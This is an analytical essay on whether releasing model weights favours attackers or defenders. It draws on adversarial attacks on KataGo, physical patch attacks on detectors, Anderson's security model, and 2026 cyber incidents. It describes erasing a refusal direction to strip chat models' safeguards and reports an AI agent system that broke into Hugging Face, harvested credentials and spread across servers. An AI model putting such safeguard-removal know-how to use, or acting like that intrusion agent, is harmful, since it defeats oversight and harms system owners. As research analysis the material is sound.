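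In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go AI KataGo. They limited their program to gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and get the network's preferred moves, but couldn't read the weights or calculate gradients from them. The program played many games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

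The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and its training took 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched version, this time with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and often that estimate dropped only one move before the capture.

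Searching further ahead helped KataGo only a little. With 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of games to the attacker. With 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, it lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker itself loses to amateurs.

Wang and colleagues then tested the same attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, even though it still used KataGo's network to predict their replies.

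The low automatic transfer rates understated the danger, because a person could understand the idea and adapt it to a new opponent. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. Other players have since used the ring strategy against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt. FineArt is closed, but that did not protect it from a weakness that researchers had found in an open program.

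The attack did not use KataGo's weights directly, but the release gave the researchers an opponent they could play without limit, its predictions for every position, and a series of weaker versions to practise on. The ring strategy would have been much harder to discover by only playing KataGo online. A closed program's own developer, however, can run the same kind of test. Wang and colleagues cite a team that attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and won 90% of games when the copy played without look-ahead and 65% when it used 800 search steps.

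Releasing KataGo publicly didn't expose these weaknesses by itself, either. The program had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses before.

### Trying to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of practice games began from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training. It used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 search steps.

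Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence for longer and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers with the same gray-box access:

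| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from more positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
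| The same | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Blocking a known attack takes little compute. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers, and training the defences had taken an eighteenth of the compute used to find the attacks. But it still didn't recognise the next variation, though a human player would find the different rings about equally easy to handle. The newly trained attacker in the table had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, and it needed less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo.

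The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps, that same attacker won only 4% of games, while the original attacker had won 97% against the unprotected version at the same setting. So a patch can be worth having even though the underlying flaw remains.

Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new transformer network at 512 steps. Tseng and colleagues think the flaw probably comes from training a program only against copies of itself, which rarely exposes it to unfamiliar strategies. If they are right, hiding the architecture would have given very little protection, because the strongest Go programs all learn in much the same way.

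*Position* (2025), a paper on defences for machine-learning models, describes the same cycle in other systems. Developers design each defence against a particular attack, then somebody breaks it with a different one, because an attacker needs only one route that the developer hasn't covered. According to NIST, one group of researchers got past 13 published defences. More durable defences have drawbacks. For example, training on adversarial inputs is expensive and usually makes a model less accurate on normal inputs.

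Developers also can't replace copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Anyone still using the 2022 version of KataGo, for example, has a program that loses to the ring strategy 97% of the time. If a company that runs a closed model has a corrected version, it can switch all its customers to it in a day.

### From the laboratory to the field

An attacker can place a stone in Go exactly where they want, but has much less control when hiding a vehicle from a drone, because the camera may see the vehicle from any height or angle, in any light.

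Zhang and colleagues at RAND used complete knowledge of three object-detection models to design colourful printed patches to confuse them. They fixed the patches to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet. When they added the patches to the footage digitally, the models detected almost nothing. The printed patches confused the models at low altitude, for instance by making one Jeep look like two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work against surveillance from realistic distances.

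Distance alone defeated the attack above 100 feet, even though these attackers had the weights, so keeping the models secret would have made no difference at that range.

The RAND team also calculated that a patch that worked 99% of the time would still let the detector identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. The team appears to have treated each frame of video as a separate chance, which would make the estimate too optimistic for the defender. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, when the view has barely changed, so the vehicle could stay hidden for longer. The trial was also small, covering one vehicle at one site, and two of the three models were not designed for desert scenes. It tested only hiding, not decoys that make a system detect targets that aren't there.

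In a simulated test on radar images, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a recognition model's score from 57% to 32%. After retraining on such images, the model scored 56%. A reflector also shows up as a bright spot, so it may attract attention to the vehicle it is meant to hide.

Simple interference disrupted a system that identifies speakers by voice more than a sophisticated attack did. The system normally identified 82% of Mandarin speakers correctly. An attack that required full knowledge of a speech-transcription model reduced this to 70%, while plain static reduced it to 56% and lower-quality audio to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack targeted a different model from the one tested. Zhang and colleagues were less reassuring about audio than about images. They cite a newer attack that needs no access to a model's weights and worked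 on other models 34–68% of the time, though researchers usually test such methods in quiet rooms with the speaker next to the microphone.

They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than the academic literature implies, because cheaper and more reliable methods exist. They also recommended combining different sensors, since a printed patch doesn't fool radar. But sensors can fail together. When an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, two of its three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have given the wrong answer.

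Later reviews agree, though they don't add new field trials. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that mathematical attacks on AI may fail in real conditions and that ordinary hacking is often more practical, provided the attacker can get into the system. It cites the RAND study, so its agreement is not fully independent. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

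### Military systems built on public models

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) are much more worried. In *Mind the Gap*, they argue that armed forces that adapt commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, inevitably give their enemies more ways to attack. An enemy can access the same base model, whether it is open or closed. Even through a closed service, outsiders can recover some of a model's training data and some information about its weights. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore consider the debate about publishing weights futile, and suggest that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models altogether.

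RAND's results largely support their argument about secrecy. In RAND's laboratory test, an attacker without any inside knowledge did most of the damage that an attacker with the weights could do. But calling secrecy "futile" goes too far, since the weights still made the attack stronger and let the attacker practise unobserved. An outsider can also infer much less about a closed model from its answers than a complete copy would reveal.

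The two studies' views on whether attacks would work in practice mostly concern different systems. Zhang and colleagues tested models that process pictures, radar and voices, where the attacker's signal has to survive distance and noise. Khlaaf and colleagues are concerned with foundation models that help with intelligence and targeting. If such a model reads intercepted messages or public web pages, the enemy may have written some of them, and text doesn't degrade with distance as an image does. RAND's reassuring result therefore doesn't cover these systems. NIST points out that text poses a different difficulty for the attacker, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and the altered text still has to make sense.

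A military model built from an open one could be especially exposed, because an enemy can download the original and develop attacks on it. If the army did only a little further training, as with ChatBIT, the two models probably still have similar gradients, and by Demontis's reasoning attacks should transfer well between them. Zhang and colleagues did not include such closely related models in their comparison, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

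The risk applies to both sides, since each can download the open models that the other's armed forces may adapt. An army could make its system harder to attack by keeping secret which base model it uses, but many of the PLA's tenders named the model.

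## Does openness help defenders as much as attackers?

Researchers practised against KataGo's published network and discovered attacks that exposed weaknesses its developer could then try to repair. Security engineers had argued about this trade-off long before anyone released a model's weights, because both attackers and defenders can search published source code for faults. In their theory, they start from a case in which openness makes no difference, then ask which departures from it help one side more than the other.

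### Anderson's equivalence result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that, under a standard model of how testers find bugs, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

In this model, a large program has many bugs, some of which show up often and others almost never. If a bug makes a random test fail with probability ε, the chance that nobody has noticed it after t tests is about e^(−εt). Defenders fix each bug as soon as they find it. After t tests, the chance that the next one hits a remaining bug is therefore:

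E(t) = Σ_i ε_i × e^(−ε_i t)

(The main text of Anderson's paper leaves out the first ε_i, but the appendix includes it.)

The result also depends on how common rare bugs are. Anderson's appendix gives reasons to expect that, in a large program, the number of bugs with a rate near ε is proportional to 1/ε. There would then be about as many bugs that fail one test in 1,000 to 10,000 as bugs that fail one in 10,000 to 100,000. Replacing the sum with an integral gives:

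E(t) ≈ ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t

Here k measures how buggy the code was to begin with. Doubling the amount of testing halves the failure rate.

Now suppose the developer hides the source code from everybody, so that every bug takes λ times as many tests to find. Each attempt by an attacker is λ times less effective, but the defenders' t tests have done only as much good as t/λ tests with the code:

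attacker's chance per attempt = (1/λ) × k/(t/λ) = k/t

The λ cancels out, as an example with k = 10 and 10,000 tests shows. With open code, an attacker's next attempt has a 10 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, or one in 1,000. A later version of the paper, Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If it is 5, the defenders' 10,000 tests without the code count as only 2,000, so an attacker who could read the code would have a one in 200 chance. An attacker who can't read it is five times less effective, so the chance is again one in 1,000.

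The open program's defenders have fixed about 16 more bugs (10 × ln 5) than the closed program's defenders to reach the same level of security, and Anderson counts this extra work as a possible reason to keep a program closed.

Secrecy does help if the defenders can read the code and the attackers can't. The attacker's chance in the example then drops to one in 5,000. Anderson expected this advantage to shrink quickly in commercial software, where a few dozen employees with access to the code test the product for some months, and then tens of thousands of outside users test it without that access.

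If openness makes attackers a times faster at finding bugs and defenders d times faster, the attacker's chance of success changes from k/t to (a/d) × k/t. For example, if attackers become five times faster and defenders twice as fast, each attempt is 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson's result is that open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions. He did not claim that this holds in practice, and compared it to a theorem that different auction rules raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions of radio spectrum raised huge sums in Britain and very little in the Netherlands, but the theorem is still useful because economists can use it to work out which conditions to check.

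In software, one such condition is the speed of repair. In the model, defenders fix a bug the moment they find it, but IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them. Customers also delay updates, sometimes sensibly, because an update can break a system they depend on. Anderson noted that most attacks over networks exploited flaws that already had a patch. He also described the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that if a program has a great many unrelated bugs, fixing one barely makes it safer, while announcing the fix makes every computer without it trivial to attack.

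The number of testers matters most when a system has many bugs that are each hard to find. Anderson gives the extreme case of a system with a million bugs, each turning up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs only one and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, with a 0.1% chance that the attacker's is among them. Openness could help by attracting more testers, but volunteers tend to skip dull parts of a program, such as the code that runs a card reader, whereas a hostile government can pay people to study those parts.

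A bug may stay unfixed even after it is found, depending on who finds it. According to Anderson, the US government preferred to hear about some flaws first so that its agencies could exploit them for a while. One company used up a nine-month grace period arguing over which department was to blame.

Bugs can also be related, so that finding one leads to others. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that protect bank customers' PINs. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. KataGo's weakness seems to be of this kind, because variations of the ring attack still worked after each repair.

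### When secrecy protects

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while the military says that loose lips sink ships. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asked when each cliché is right.

*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains that Swire's model ranks the relevant factors as high or low without putting numbers on them. Secrecy protects best when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one and can't easily share what they learned. Defenders also lose little by keeping secrets when outsiders have nothing useful to contribute. An army hides the position of its landmines because an enemy may get only one chance to cross the field, and outsiders won't help improve the layout. Software is usually the opposite, because an attacker can buy a copy, attack it at home as often as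 necessary and post the results online.

By this reasoning, a public chatbot is much more like software than like a minefield, because millions of people can try to trick it, see each answer and share the prompts that work. Keeping its weights private slows attackers down but can't keep most of its weaknesses secret for long. A military image-recognition system that outsiders can't query is more like a minefield, so hiding its weights, or even which open model the army started from, should protect it more.

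### Why AI may differ from software

AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments for openness from software security. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, holding back the largest version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. Critics replied that malicious users would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the model to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that the delay was pointless.

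Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against applying these arguments from software security to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a programmer can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it automatically over the internet. Other fields lack some or all of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system of locks. A vaccine for a new virus may be hard to develop, as it has been for HIV. Knowing how to enrich uranium helps a country build a nuclear bomb but is of little use in building shelters against one.

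AI can exploit human habits, which are also hard to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, exploiting people's normally useful habit of recognising one another by voice. A company can tell its staff to call back before they transfer money, but every other company has to adopt the same rule and get people to follow it. Software that detects artificial voices would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes raise false alarms.

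Attackers can also test their text against detectors. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news, partly to help others detect such text. When they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector could also train on many of them.

A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the material but not to produce it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A new idea mainly helps strong laboratories, while trained weights help people who can't afford the training. The same applies to defenders. A company like Facebook, which has many AI researchers, may learn little from a publication about attacks on its platform.

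Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a developer considering a release should ask which decision it would want the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that someone else would soon have published the same thing, because every developer could say that. Their approach addresses the problem that releases can each look harmless but together do a lot of harm. But a single company that follows the rule while its competitors ignore it may give up the benefits of release without preventing any harm.

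Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They measured nothing, deliberately left out economic and scientific benefits, and wrote when the main worry was fake text. AI systems now find flaws in software, the area where Shevlane and Dafoe thought repair was easiest. Their framework is therefore more favourable to open models in network security than their general conclusion suggests.

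### Does openness make the model itself safer?

Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter made two claims about defence, either of which could be true without the other. They said that outsiders can make an open model safer by studying it, and that open models help people protect other systems.

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that whether a model refuses a request depends largely on one pattern in the numbers that its layers pass to each other. Erasing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers could not have done this through an ordinary chat service, which shows only the text.

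The discovery shows developers how fragile their safeguards are and gives anyone with the weights a cheap way to remove them. Developers can use it to build a sturdier next model, but that won't stop people who already have the old one from misusing it.

Some research that requires a model's weights can be done without making them public. A developer can run the experiments itself or give selected outsiders special access, as American companies did when they let government testers switch off some safeguards. Open release adds the research that these people would not have done. That could be a lot, because a developer chooses few outsiders and may avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it. But publishing a model doesn't guarantee that somebody will find its faults quickly. Nobody discovered how to beat KataGo in its first three years as a public program.

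In Anderson's model, an attacker's chance of success per attempt is k/t, which falls as defenders test and repair the system. If nobody updates a downloaded copy, the chance stays the same as on the day of the download, and rises when researchers publish better attacks. A company that runs an open model in its own product can install a corrected version, but someone who keeps a model because it will help with a crime has a strong reason not to.

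Suppose a developer learns a month after release that its model gives reliable help with a serious crime, and that the model would stay useful to criminals for two years. If the developer withdrew a closed model at once, criminals would have had it for one month, whereas they could use an open model for the full two years. Anthropic switched Claude Fable off worldwide in June 2026, which no developer can do with an open model. The difference matters less if criminals can already download another model that is just as good, and more if the release is the first of its kind.

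A developer that releases a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, keeps some ability to change course. It can watch how people use a smaller version, or offer the full model as a service for a few months, before it publishes the weights. This catches only the problems that appear during the trial.

Defenders also benefit because nobody can recall the weights. They can keep using a model on their own machines during an emergency, when the provider of a hosted service could refuse a request or close their account.

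### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend.

The company's staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first sent the material to leading models on commercial services. The requests had to include real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, on their own servers. Analysis agents running on it reconstructed the timeline and separated real damage from decoys in hours, a job the company estimated would usually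 take days.

This is good evidence that an open model helped with an investigation, but it doesn't show that one stopped the attack. Different AI tools had detected the attack, and Hugging Face doesn't name the models behind them. The company also has an interest in open models succeeding, since its business depends on people sharing them.

The gain depends on what else the staff could have used. They might have worked by hand for some days or, if they had arranged it beforehand, used a closed model with fewer restrictions, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Willison reported OpenAI had announced for selected defenders. That would have solved the problem of blocked requests, but the company was also concerned about sending out the working credentials in the log. It avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

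Hugging Face did not know which model the attackers had used, so the case doesn't show whether open models also helped the attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the company was investigating the incident with OpenAI. GLM-5.2 would, however, be convenient for an attacker for the same reasons it was convenient for the investigators. Government testers likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Hugging Face wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before they need one.

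The case also shows that a rival's open release can help the other country's defenders, which complicates a simple account of national rivalry. An American company defended itself with a Chinese model, and Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) says it had tried an American one first.

### Could open models do what Claude Mythos did?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers so they could fix flaws before others had similar tools. Anthropic expected defenders to benefit most in the long run but thought attackers could have the advantage at first. If cheap open models could already do the same work, restricting Mythos would have delayed few attackers while leaving many defenders without help.

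In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle tested whether small or cheap models, including six with open weights, could recognise flaws that Anthropic had publicised. He gave them only the relevant code. All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion weights per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, was much harder. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b explained all of it, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

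Fort gave the models the faulty function instead of making them search for it. He also gave them some context, including the fact that one of the function's values came from the network. He acknowledges that his test doesn't show that open models can find and exploit such flaws by themselves.

After a reader asked what happens once the flaw is fixed, Fort ran six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD function. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. At that two-thirds error rate, scanning 10,000 functions without flaws would raise more than 6,600 false alarms. The real figure would probably be lower, because a function that recently had a serious flaw looks more suspicious than most, but someone would still have to check many reports.

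Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) set a harder search by giving five models, two of which it counted as open, the whole file that contained each flaw. Only three of the 80 attempts ranked the right function first and explained part of the problem, and none explained it fully. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are public in the sense that anyone can pay to use them. Some accounts cite it as further evidence for open models, but only the agent software was open source. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in the encryption library Botan in three out of three runs. Only Opus found the OpenBSD flaw, and neither model fully reproduced two others.

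Vidoc's staff also started from the right files, but they had each model split the file into chunks and sent a separate agent to examine each chunk. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks. When Semgrep gave the same two models that file in one piece, they put the right function first in only two of 16 attempts. In seven others, Opus reached it only after starting with a wrong answer. The prompts differed too, so chunking may not explain all of the improvement. The comparison still supports Fort's view that the system around a model can matter as much as the model, though all three companies sell such systems.

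Anyone searching a real program for flaws also has to choose which files to scan. Vidoc put the cost at under $30 per file, so scanning a program with 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000, though an attacker can stop after finding one useful flaw. Willison points out that users of open-source software can share the cost, because a flaw that one of them pays to find gets fixed for all of them.

These experiments are from April 2026, and open models have improved since. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, and defenders can download it to search their own code. These improvements strengthen both Fort's case for open models as a defensive tool and the case for worrying about them.

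### DARPA's contest

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The rules required the teams to release their systems as open source.

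The released systems relied largely on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the contest is evidence for publishing tools but little evidence about publishing weights. It does suggest one way to make openness favour defenders, which is to publish the part of such a system that repairs flaws along with the part that finds them. An attacker can use the part that finds flaws but has little use for the part that repairs them, so publishing both should help defenders more if the patches are good and owners install them quickly. The contest tested the quality of the patches but not how long ordinary users take to install them.

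### The PHP flaws

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request used up PHP's memory at exactly the wrong moment, one of the flaws could cause PHP to leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

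Closed models helped to expose the flaws in PHP. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), security researchers had audited PHP with models from OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. A team at the security firm Calif turned the flaws into working attacks and warned PHP's maintainers.

But an ordinary security audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, when nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. The PHP security team decides by consensus, and its members could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking other software. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work stopped and restarted for months. After the AI-assisted review raised the alarm in August 2026, the fix took seven to twelve weeks.

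Attackers were almost as fast. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that mass activity began shortly after the release, as Rescorla's argument would predict. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. Many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP and how to check that the update had worked. Many servers were running outdated versions.

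Accounts of the damage conflict. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote on 30 October that a wave of mass hacking had largely been averted. Five days later, the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described the attack as ravaging servers. Both may be partly right, since attackers can exploit a flaw on many neglected servers without causing the general collapse people had feared.

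An audit had found the flaw two years earlier without any frontier model, so finding it was evidently not the main obstacle for defenders. The maintainers acted because Calif, using the models, proved that the flaw was dangerous. An open model of equal ability could have given defenders the same proof, but it would also have given it to attackers before a fix existed.

### Where repair takes years

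Keeping the best models closed gives defenders roughly as much extra time as the best open models take to catch up. In October 2026, open models were six to seven months behind for cyber attacks. The PHP maintainers needed less than three months to publish a fix once they took the flaw seriously, so six months would have been enough for that, though not for getting the fix onto every server. Six months makes little difference if a power company needs five years to replace vulnerable equipment, because attackers would still have four and a half years after an equally capable open model appeared.

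A company that keeps a model closed also chooses who gets to defend themselves first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic has limited staff and expertise and is bound to miss some flaws. If one of those flaws is in the software of a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed had no say in that choice. An open model would let the hospital search its own systems, but this helps only if the hospital has people who can run the model and equipment that somebody can repair.

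Biology, Amodei's example, is the hardest case for supporters of open release. In the terms of Anderson's model, openness might make attackers and defenders equally good at finding weaknesses, but attackers would still win because defenders can't act on what they find quickly enough. Open models could help design a vaccine, but testing it, manufacturing it and vaccinating millions of people would still take time.

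None of the four cases tests this argument, because they all concern software. Its strength depends on how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already learn, and on whether that person has the laboratory skills to use what it provides. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the danger comes from people who are skilled enough to follow the instructions but could not have worked them out themselves. Nobody knows how many of these people want to cause a pandemic, but one would be enough, and nobody could take the weights back from that person, whatever was later discovered about the model.

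If a model is good enough at both software and biology, its developer faces a difficult choice about whether to release the weights. The developer can't publish them for network defenders alone, and anyone who downloads them can easily remove the model's refusal to discuss biological viruses.
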